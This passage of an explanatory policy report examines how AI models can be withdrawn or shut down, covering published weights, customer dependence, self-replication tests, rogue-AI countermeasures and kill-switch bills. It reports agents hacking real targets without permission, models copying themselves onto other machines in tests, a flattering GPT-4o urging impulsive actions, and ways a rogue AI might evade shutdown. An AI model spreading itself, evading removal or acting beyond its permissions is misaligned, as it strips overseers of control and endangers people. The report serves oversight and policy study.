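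The developer also loses the power to repair the model once its weights are published. Before Claude Fable 5 returned from its suspension in summer 2026, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique behind the suspension in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic could apply it to every user because all requests passed through a service that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. Somebody who runs published weights on their own machines can leave out such a classifier.

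Stolen weights are even harder to recall, because the thief hides them and the developer may not know that a copy exists. The developer can at least identify and contact a licensed customer, such as the bank in the earlier example. But if the customer runs the model on an isolated network, the developer may be able to do little more than ask the customer to shut it down.

Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is on classified military networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes an executive's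 declaration that the company has no remote kill switch on those networks. He added that it can't see what military users type, and can deliver updates only if the government and its cloud provider approve.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its account is what one would expect of a network designed to exclude outsiders. If the company had found a dangerous fault in that version of Claude, it could have warned the Pentagon and offered a corrected model. An expiring licence would have given Anthropic more power, but the Pentagon would have seen that power as the danger it was complaining about.

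### Customers who can't do without the model

The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude shows how long it can take to remove an AI system, even when the customer wants it gone. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for the removal. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military kept using Claude for intelligence work and operations, according to a BBC report published by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

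The obstacles to replacing Claude were mostly in the systems around it. Palantir's Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor's estimate that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon also allowed exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative".

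*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. The department did not confirm until October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, so the removal took more than seven months and missed the deadline by over a month. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved months earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the BBC's sources, who said Claude was still widely used a week before the October announcement. Michael was defending his department's policy, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

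Dependence explains only part of the delay. Military Times found that some users were stalling and others were preparing to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. Users would presumably have complied faster with an order about an immediate danger. But many organisations would find it harder to remove a model than the Pentagon did, since it controlled its own networks, had several rival suppliers and was under orders from the top to remove Claude.

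Individuals can come to depend on a model too. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. About 13 per cent of the posts described relying on the model for work, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. One creative professional called the loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had joined the protest or replied to it, so the percentages don't measure how common such dependence is among ordinary users.

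### The essay on "un-unpluggability"

The essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which grew out of a conversation with officials at the British Foreign Office, lists six properties that make any system hard to shut down. It calls this difficulty "un-unpluggability". The essay covers only what would make shutting down an AI system difficult, not whether the system would want to avoid it. A system with enough of any one property can be hard to shut down, even without the other five.

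Rapid growth is a problem when a system gains power before anybody can react. Present systems can do harm before their developers respond, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But OpenAI's agents did not become more capable during that attack, so it is only a partial example of the problem described in the essay.

The evidence is much stronger for imperceptibility, which means that people fail to notice the system's power or the harm it is doing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. Anthropic's monitoring, described earlier, missed half of a set of simulated attacks every time.

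Fable 5 was robust, in that it could keep running when parts failed. Customers could reach it through Anthropic's own platform and three large cloud companies. A single government letter still stopped it everywhere, because Anthropic could withdraw it from all four. Spare capacity protects a service against accidents, but it hinders a deliberate shutdown only if no single party controls all the parts, as is the case with published weights.

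Dependence is the property current systems show most clearly. The essay predicted that it would matter first, and suggested that emotional dependence might cause as much resistance as economic dependence. The protest over GPT-4o and the Pentagon's missed deadline both fit that forecast.

An AI system can be defended through persuasion and legal protection as well as weapons and hacking. People defended GPT-4o, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Nothing in the episode suggests that GPT-4o was trying to protect itself. Anthropic defended Claude by challenging the government's restrictions in two courts. It won in California against the broader federal restrictions, but the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's ban by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD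 Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

The last property is expansion, meaning that a system spreads or copies itself. For now, people do most of the copying. A system that could copy itself without help would raise further problems, which the next section covers.

The list is useful for finding weak points but offers no way to measure them, and the Fable 5 case suggests that the properties matter less than who controls the system. The essay raises the question of who the "we" is that intends to unplug something, but does little to answer it.

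### Three withdrawals compared

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT adds to each conversation. This reduced the problem quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI could reverse the update because it had kept the old version and every conversation ran through its servers. But the rollback couldn't undo anything users had done on the model's advice in the meantime.

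OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying users. He later said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Restoring GPT-4o was easy because OpenAI had never stopped serving it to developers through its API.

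OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That share of the 700 million weekly users Willison mentions for the previous August would still be 700,000 people. The weights remained in use after that, since OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* promised continued access through the API.

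The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 three days after the model's release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling the model. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so customers could use those instead. Access to Fable 5 resumed first on Anthropic's own services, with outside cloud platforms to follow. The model returned with a new classifier that blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made it slightly less useful than before.

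| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use before withdrawal | 4 days | About 15 months | 3 days |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | US government |
| What made withdrawal possible | A saved earlier version and control of the servers | Control of ChatGPT | Anthropic's control of access on every platform |
| How it ended | The earlier version stayed | Paying users got the model back within days | The model returned with stricter safeguards |
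| Main cost to users | Bad advice before the rollback | Broken working habits and distress | 19 days without the model |

Anthropic's statement objected to "recalling" a commercial model over a minor flaw. In the terms used here, none of the three was a recall, because the companies still had the weights, which is also why they could easily bring back GPT-4o and Fable 5.

If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering version, it could have released a better one but couldn't have made anybody switch. A speaker quoted by the Marketing AI Institute made the same point at the time. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic tested several other models on the task that had alarmed the government, and those models found the same software flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, from a series whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot publishes. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but if the result is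 right, Washington suspended one model while the same ability remained available in another that no government could withdraw.

### The value of being able to change one's mind

Economists worked out the theory of such choices in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered a wild area that a government could either develop now or preserve for the time being. If the government waits, it may learn how much the wilderness is worth, and it can still build later. If it builds now, it may learn this too late to preserve the land. Preservation therefore has an additional value, called quasi-option value, which comes purely from keeping the choice open.

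Claude Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result, which he called the irreversibility effect. A planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will take the irreversible step too often, because the average leaves out what the planner could learn by waiting. Neither result assumes that the planner dislikes risk, but both assume that waiting brings useful information. If a developer learned nothing about a model from a year of supervised use, that year would have no option value.

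The release of an AI model can be treated in the same way. Suppose that a release gains 10 if the model turns out to be safe. If the model turns out to be harmful, the release loses 200 when nobody can withdraw it, but only 20 when the developer can. With p as the chance of harm, the expected values are:

Irrevocable release: 10(1 − p) − 200p = 10 − 210p

Revocable release: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

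| | Expected value at a 10% chance of harm | Chance of harm at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable release | −11 | 4.8% |
| Revocable release | +7 | 33% |

The same model, with the same risk, is therefore worth releasing only if the release can be revoked. Keeping the model back is worth 0, so a sensible developer who could only release it irrevocably wouldn't release it. For that developer, the ability to withdraw the model is worth 7, the difference between a revocable release and no release.

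The result depends on the withdrawal working. If it succeeds with probability q, and a failed withdrawal results in the full loss of 200, the expected value at a 10 per cent chance of harm is −11 + 18q, so the release is worthwhile only if q is above 61 per cent. It may be lower than that for a developer that has lost track of some copies or has licensed the weights to customers on isolated networks.

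Dependence also increases the loss from withdrawing a model, even when the withdrawal succeeds. At a 10 per cent chance of harm, the revocable release stops being worthwhile once the loss from a harmful model reaches 90. That loss may be close to 90 for an established service and much lower for a new one.

David Collingridge described this drift, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else relies on it that change is slow and expensive.

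GPT-4o roughly fits the pattern. In April, OpenAI rolled back a four-day-old update in about a day. When it removed the 15-month-old model in August, Altman promised after about a day to reverse the decision. The comparison is imperfect because the April rollback returned users to a version they already knew, while the August removal took one away.

### Reasons to publish weights anyway

All three withdrawals are also arguments for irrevocable release. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, companies abroad that used Fable 5 had no say. A company that had built its work on published weights would have kept its model. If GPT-4o's weights had been published, the people who missed it could have kept using it as long as they had suitable machines. Publishing weights also helps competition, because many firms can offer the same model and customers can switch between them.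 Researchers can examine the weights directly, and organisations with little money can adapt the model without the developer's permission.

Suppose these benefits raise the gain from a safe model from 10 to 15. Publication is then the better choice if the chance of harm is below 2.7 per cent. At 1 per cent, publication is worth 12.9 and the revocable release 9.7. At 10 per cent, publication is worth −6.5 and the revocable release 7. So the argument for openness is good for models that are very probably harmless, but it weakens quickly as the risk grows.

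Supporters can also question the loss of 200. That figure should include only the harm that publication adds, which may be small if similar weights are already public. With a loss of 20 from a harmful model, publication would be worth 11.5 even at a 10 per cent chance of harm. This is a fair point about a model that catches up with others, but it doesn't apply to the first model with a new and dangerous ability. The same argument could also justify a long series of releases, each slightly riskier than the one before.

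Some customers could get most of the independence they want from a private licensed copy. The bank's model keeps running if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its prices, and the weights stay with one known holder. Ten banks are also far more likely than the public to delete a file when asked. But private copies do little for researchers and small firms that can't afford a licence, so they replace only part of what publication offers.

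### Staged release, fallbacks and rehearsed withdrawal

A developer can delay the decision to publish a model's weights by releasing the model in stages. A small group tries it first, then the public uses it through an API, and the weights become public last, if at all. The developer can reverse every step before the weights are published. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, to only a small number of trusted partners.

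Suppose that publishing a safe model after a trial period gains 14, which allows for a small loss from the delay. The developer withdraws every harmful model that the trial reveals, at a loss of 20, but each one that it misses causes a loss of 200. If the chance of harm is 10 per cent and the trial catches 80 per cent of harmful models, the plan is worth 7, the same as permanent API access. Its value rises to 8.8 if the trial catches 90 per cent and falls to 1.6 if it catches only half.

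Small trials can easily miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of producing it at least once. A 95 per cent chance requires about 30,000 conversations. Somebody also has to recognise the fault. OpenAI's trial in April 2025 failed in this respect because the users who tried the flattering model seemed to like it. OpenAI responded by planning an extra trial phase for volunteers, adding tests for flattery, and promising to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

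Fallbacks make the withdrawal of a model less disruptive for the people who depend on it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* collects advice from security companies, which recommend that businesses list the models they use and the processes that rely on them. They also suggest having a backup plan for the most important processes and, where possible, more than one supplier. Michael drew the same conclusion at the Pentagon, where he said that relying on only one model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

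A second supplier helps if one model has to be switched off, but not if the danger affects AI models in general. In that case, the invoice service's customers would need people who still know how to pay bills by hand. People lose this skill when they don't use it, and maintaining it costs money that competitors may choose not to spend.

Users also need time to adjust. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement of GPT-4o, but users eventually got 15 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the wider protest into themes and found that users' concerns included notice periods, the pace of retirement and the readiness of replacements. A developer can address all of these in a planned retirement, but it has no time to give notice in an emergency, so customers have to prepare beforehand.

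The best way to find out whether they have prepared is to rehearse. The invoice company could announce an hour each quarter in which it switches the model off, moves the most urgent work to an older version or to people, and records what breaks. That would take four hours a year, about 0.05 per cent of the service's running time. Few companies seem to do anything like it. According to ITPro, Kiteworks, which sells security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks benefits from a high figure, but even half of it would be worrying.

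A developer could write the same exercise into a licence. The bank would shut down its copy of the model on an agreed day, report how long this took and list every backup of the weights. The developer would still have to trust that the list was complete, but it would learn before an emergency whether anyone at the bank knew how to switch the model off.

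## Stopping an AI that runs on many networks

The hardest system to stop would have copies on machines in many countries, and the owners of those machines, unlike the bank in the earlier example, would not know they were running it. Nobody has reported such a system. Officials could not order its owner to act, and shutting down any one site would leave the other copies running.

### What an AI would need in order to spread

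A model would have to get hold of its own weights, find enough hardware to run them, pay for that hardware or steal time on it, and avoid notice throughout.

Isolated networks and limits on outbound data make it hard to remove a model's weights from a guarded site, but an agent running a model with published weights can download them. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An agent program could also spread without copying any weights by sending its requests to a model through an API, but the model's developer could disable every copy by refusing the requests.

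Hardware is a tighter limit for the largest models. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters fills a terabyte of memory, which takes at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. The same model would need at least 63 home computers with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory each, and they would have to exchange data over home internet connections for every token. Hijacked personal computers therefore suit small models much better than large ones.

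Renting 13 accelerators at an illustrative $2 an hour each would cost about $228,000 a year. Every copy of the AI would have to earn or steal that much. A copy could avoid paying by using somebody's accelerators without permission, but the owner might notice that they were busy.

Spreading also has to outpace removal. If each copy creates b new copies a week on average, and defenders then remove a fraction r of the total, the number of copies is multiplied each week by

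(1 + b)(1 − r)

If the number of copies grows by half each week, defenders have to remove more than a third of them each week to reduce the total. Even if they removed half each week, 1,000 copies would take about 24 weeks to fall to one, and that one could start copying itself again. Defenders can try to slow the copying, speed up the removal, or both.

### How far current models meet these conditions

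AISI tests the separate skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which includes buying computing time from a cloud company and passing identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tasks. AISI reported in December 2025 that two models had succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by that summer. Models did best at obtaining money and computing time. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

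Success rates on separate tasks overstate a model's ability to do all of them in a row. If spreading took four steps, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, an attempt would have a 13 per cent chance of succeeding. Ten attempts would have a 75 per cent chance of at least one success, although each failure could alert somebody. AISI treats failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model probably can't replicate, but doesn't treat success on all of them as proof that it can.

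These 2025 scores predate every model released in 2026, and AISI does not seem to have published newer ones by late October. Its other tests suggest that the scores are out of date. In 2026, AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step simulated attacks.

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a more direct test in 2026 by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Palisade told several models to break into another computer on a controlled network and copy themselves onto it. Some succeeded, copying both the weights and the software that runs them. The models tested included GPT-5.4, but outside researchers don't normally have the weights of closed models like it, so the copied weights were presumably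 published ones.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in the research, told The Guardian that this was probably the first demonstration of its kind. But he pointed out that the researchers had planted the weaknesses the models exploited, and he compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each new copy would almost certainly attract attention.

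An incident at AISI supports his last point. In July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI was much slower to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face. Both organisations employ security staff, but a small firm with a few accelerators might not look at its network traffic.

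Current models appear to meet some of the conditions in tests, but nobody has shown one meeting all of them outside tests. The evidence is weakest on whether a copy could earn enough to cover its expenses and stay hidden for months.

### Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to an AI system that has already spread around the world. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and worldwide. He assumed that the system threatened human survival or the continuity of government, and he left out local measures such as cutting the power to one site.

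The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads at high altitude. Each explosion sends an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, where it induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the fast first part of the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. That voltage could permanently damage small components attached to the antenna.

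Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and Vermeer thinks large computing sites may be especially well shielded. A weight enclave that followed the SL5 draft would have 100 decibels of shielding to keep keys from leaking out. That shielding would also protect a rogue model inside, because it would reduce a field of 50,000 volts per metre to half a volt per metre.

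A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. There would also have to be a delay between explosions, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

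The explosions could cripple the power grids, telephones and computers that people would need to fight any surviving copies. Unless other nuclear powers had credible warning, they would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Nobody can find out how well the method works without trying it. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable, and that officials who know which sites to target would probably do better to cut the power there.

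### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would mainly slow the copying. Copies that were already running would continue, so somebody would still have to find and delete them, without the internet to coordinate the work. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

| Target | What the United States would have to control | How a rogue AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, which directs traffic between networks | Nearly all of the largest backbone companies, many of them foreign | It might set up routes through smaller networks |
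| The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run its root servers | It could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables | Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

The domain name system looks the easiest to reach, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. A capable AI could also use numerical addresses directly, since the system exists because people find names easier to remember than numbers.

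Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to help. But disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. That could hamper a large model considerably, because sending its weights over a much slower connection could take months instead of hours. Existing copies could still exchange messages, which need far less capacity.

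The harm would fall on banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the industrial systems that run power and water plants. Vermeer thinks attacks on routing or the domain name system might work for a while, but he doubts they would defeat a highly capable AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds that a partial shutdown could still disrupt such an AI, though the AI would probably keep spreading.

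### Specialised AI sent against the rogue system

Vermeer's last option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing time the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would instead speed up removal by finding and deleting the rogue AI's copies.

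Both could in principle reach any machine the rogue AI could reach. They would do less damage than nuclear explosions or an internet shutdown. But they would have to break into computers whose owners had done nothing wrong, and the vermin would slow those computers down for everybody. Their makers might also lose control of them. An emergency stop built into the vermin would help afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it, so Vermeer regards it as optional.

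The hunter AI has a similar problem. It needs enough independence to beat an opponent that obeys no rules, so the limits that keep it under human control might make it lose. Its operators could give it an advantage by running it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather stolen computing time. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than his other options, but calls them highly speculative.

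Vermeer suggests using the AI tools first, then a network shutdown, and nuclear explosions only as a last resort. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, would first cut the rogue system off from networks, computing or power, because the AI tools can't do that immediately, and then use the tools to remove what remained. However, tools that travel over the internet can't reach copies of the system on disconnected machines, so engineers would have to carry the tools in by hand or reconnect one region at a time.

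### Preparing before an emergency

Officials can shut down a data centre much more easily if they already know where it is. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that the shutdown is relatively straightforward if the rogue system is confined to data centres. They see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting large sites. They rated location checks built into chips much lower because there wasn't even a working prototype, but they were writing before Nvidia introduced its tracking software.

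A register of large clusters would not show which machines were running the rogue AI. Investigators would have to trace it, for instance through its internet addresses, and Barnett and colleagues warn that this could be effectively impossible if it had spread to personal computers. They list power cuts, electromagnetic weapons and widespread cyberattacks as subjects for research in that case, but do not claim that any would work.

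Their other emergency measures would make spreading harder or limit the damage. Cloud companies, payment services and websites that offer freelance work could check their customers' identities more strictly. Security teams could look for weaknesses before a rogue AI finds them, and governments could urge the public not to help it. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have automatic cut-outs to keep one failure from setting off others.

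Gruetzemacher would reserve these automatic cut-outs mainly for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Against an AI that resists control, officials would go through a planned series of steps, each more severe than the last and approved at a higher level. They would take a step only when the harm from the incident was roughly as great as the harm the step would cause.

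Officials would also need a way to find out who or what was behind an attack. In a RAND exercise, people playing the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for any international response. Otherwise, a government might blame a rival state for a rogue AI's attack, or mistake a rival's attack for a rogue AI's.

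Gruetzemacher warns that restarting would also be dangerous, because dormant copies of the AI could survive on ordinary devices and resume when people reconnected the network. The remedy would be to restart machines in a restricted "safe mode" and keep them there until engineers had checked them. Replacing the computers and network equipment would be more certain to work but enormously expensive, and Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose it unless there were a near-existential disaster.

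During a deliberate network shutdown, power stations, water plants and hospitals would have to work without the internet. Grid operators already plan for a "black start", in which a few power stations that can start without outside electricity help restart the others. Their staff would also need local controls, instructions stored on site, and radios or telephones that don't depend on the internet. Gruetzemacher also proposes requiring two people to authenticate themselves in person before a large power plant restarts. This would stop a rogue AI from restarting the plant remotely but, like any two-person rule, could cause delays.

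Supply chains could suffer severe shocks if the network stayed down for days, so preparations would also need to cover food and medicine. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global disaster, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. Better preparation would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because the shutdown would kill fewer people.

### Whether the case is likely enough to plan for

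Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, told The Guardian that the world was "rapidly approaching" the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. O'Reilly expects even medium-strength monitoring to make the results look much less alarming. They disagree mainly about how well ordinary networks are defended, which a test with planted weaknesses can't settle.

Others object to planning for the opposite reason. Gruetzemacher says there is little work on such incidents because people assume that nobody could manage one. That may be true if the system is far more capable than people, but it would be a poor reason to ignore weaker systems. A few dozen copies of a mediocre model on rented machines in five countries would be a serious nuisance, and cloud companies that had agreed in advance whom to call could probably remove most of them. This case seems much more likely than the one Vermeer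 analysed, and responding to it would require none of his three options.

Some preparation would be worthwhile even if the extreme case were very unlikely. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, and preparation would reduce the damage by $1 trillion, spending up to $1 billion a year would be justified. The forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defences able to stop a superintelligent system from doing harm would also stop people who tried to use one to do harm. Backup radios and practised restarts would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

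That argument doesn't apply to weapons with no other use against AI, or to tools that could themselves escape control. Vermeer calls for more research into technical options, but he considers prevention most important because he found no reliable way to end such a crisis.

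## Who may order a shutdown, and at what risk

An AI company can switch off a model that it runs, but it may not want to. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that lets officials order the shutdown of a model because it is out of control. Several bills would create such a power, and the European Union already has something similar in its AI Act. The measures differ most in who makes the decision:

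| Measure | Systems covered | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline and appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some adapted versions | Each developer sets its own in a safety plan | Developer | Shutdown ability in place before training; no official order to appeal against | Vetoed in September 2024 |
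| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before | 10 deaths, $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, or loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | Company can object within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days | In a House committee |
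| AI Emergency Button Act | Advanced models sold in the United States | The model becomes uncontrollable | Developer | No official order to appeal against | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | AI agents on an organisation's network | An agent exceeds its approved limits | The organisation | A year for NIST to write standards; no official order to appeal against | Announced on 9 September 2026 |
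| Governor Newsom's order | The most advanced models | None yet | California's lawmakers, after a study | Recommendations due by 16 November 2026 | In force, but requires only a study |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems for listed uses such as hiring, and safety parts of regulated products | The overseer's judgement | The person overseeing the system | Duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Law, but not yet applicable |
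| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models that can do many different tasks | A breach of the Act, or a serious risk across the EU | European Commission | No fixed deadline; company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice | In force |

### California's veto and second attempt

SB 1047 would have required that, before training a covered model, a developer be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. In the earlier example, that includes the copies in the company's own data centre but not those in the bank's. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off a customer's models.

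Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, he revived parts of it in an executive order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order does not require anyone to install a kill switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that officials and outside experts had until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. They were also to consider placing independent monitors inside AI laboratories and widening the list of incidents that companies must report. Newsom announced the experts five days after the order (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

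Newsom might call a special session of the legislature before he leaves office, according to UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, which relays reporting by Al Jazeera. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy notes in the article that the vetoed bill required safeguards before training began, while the order concerns ways to stop a system. The timing matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a duty that starts when a company releases a model would have come too late.

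### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. The sponsors' draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules, and would have to consider milder steps too, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. An emergency would go through these stages:

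1. The company reports an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary finds that a covered incident has occurred, the department can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the weights and records, tells users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
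4. The department checks this through an audit or inspection, and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order remains in force throughout.
6. The company can take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Because the weights must be preserved, this power allows a model to be stopped but not recalled. Preserving the weights is sensible because investigators need them to find out what went wrong, but somebody then has to guard them.

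The 15-day deadline for reports fits poorly with an emergency power. On 20 July, OpenAI recognised its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, which had begun on 11 July. The bill would have let it wait until 4 August to report the attack. Moran has proposed a separate AI Incident Reporting Act with a seven-day deadline, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece reprinted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Even seven days is long compared with the 30 minutes in which OpenAI now aims to alert its own staff.

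The bill defines loss of control very broadly, to include any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users might qualify, although shutting it down would be a disproportionate response.

The bill is narrow in other ways. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only companies that offer a system to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether the bill would reach an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the sponsors probably wrote the exclusion without knowing about the attack. A start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue would also be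 exempt, and a bank that runs a licensed model only for its own staff probably would be too.

The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not afford to disobey for long. But a company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting down. The department could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would take time.

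The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. He will have more influence in the next Congress because House Democrats have elected him to chair their caucus.

### Bills that put the decision elsewhere

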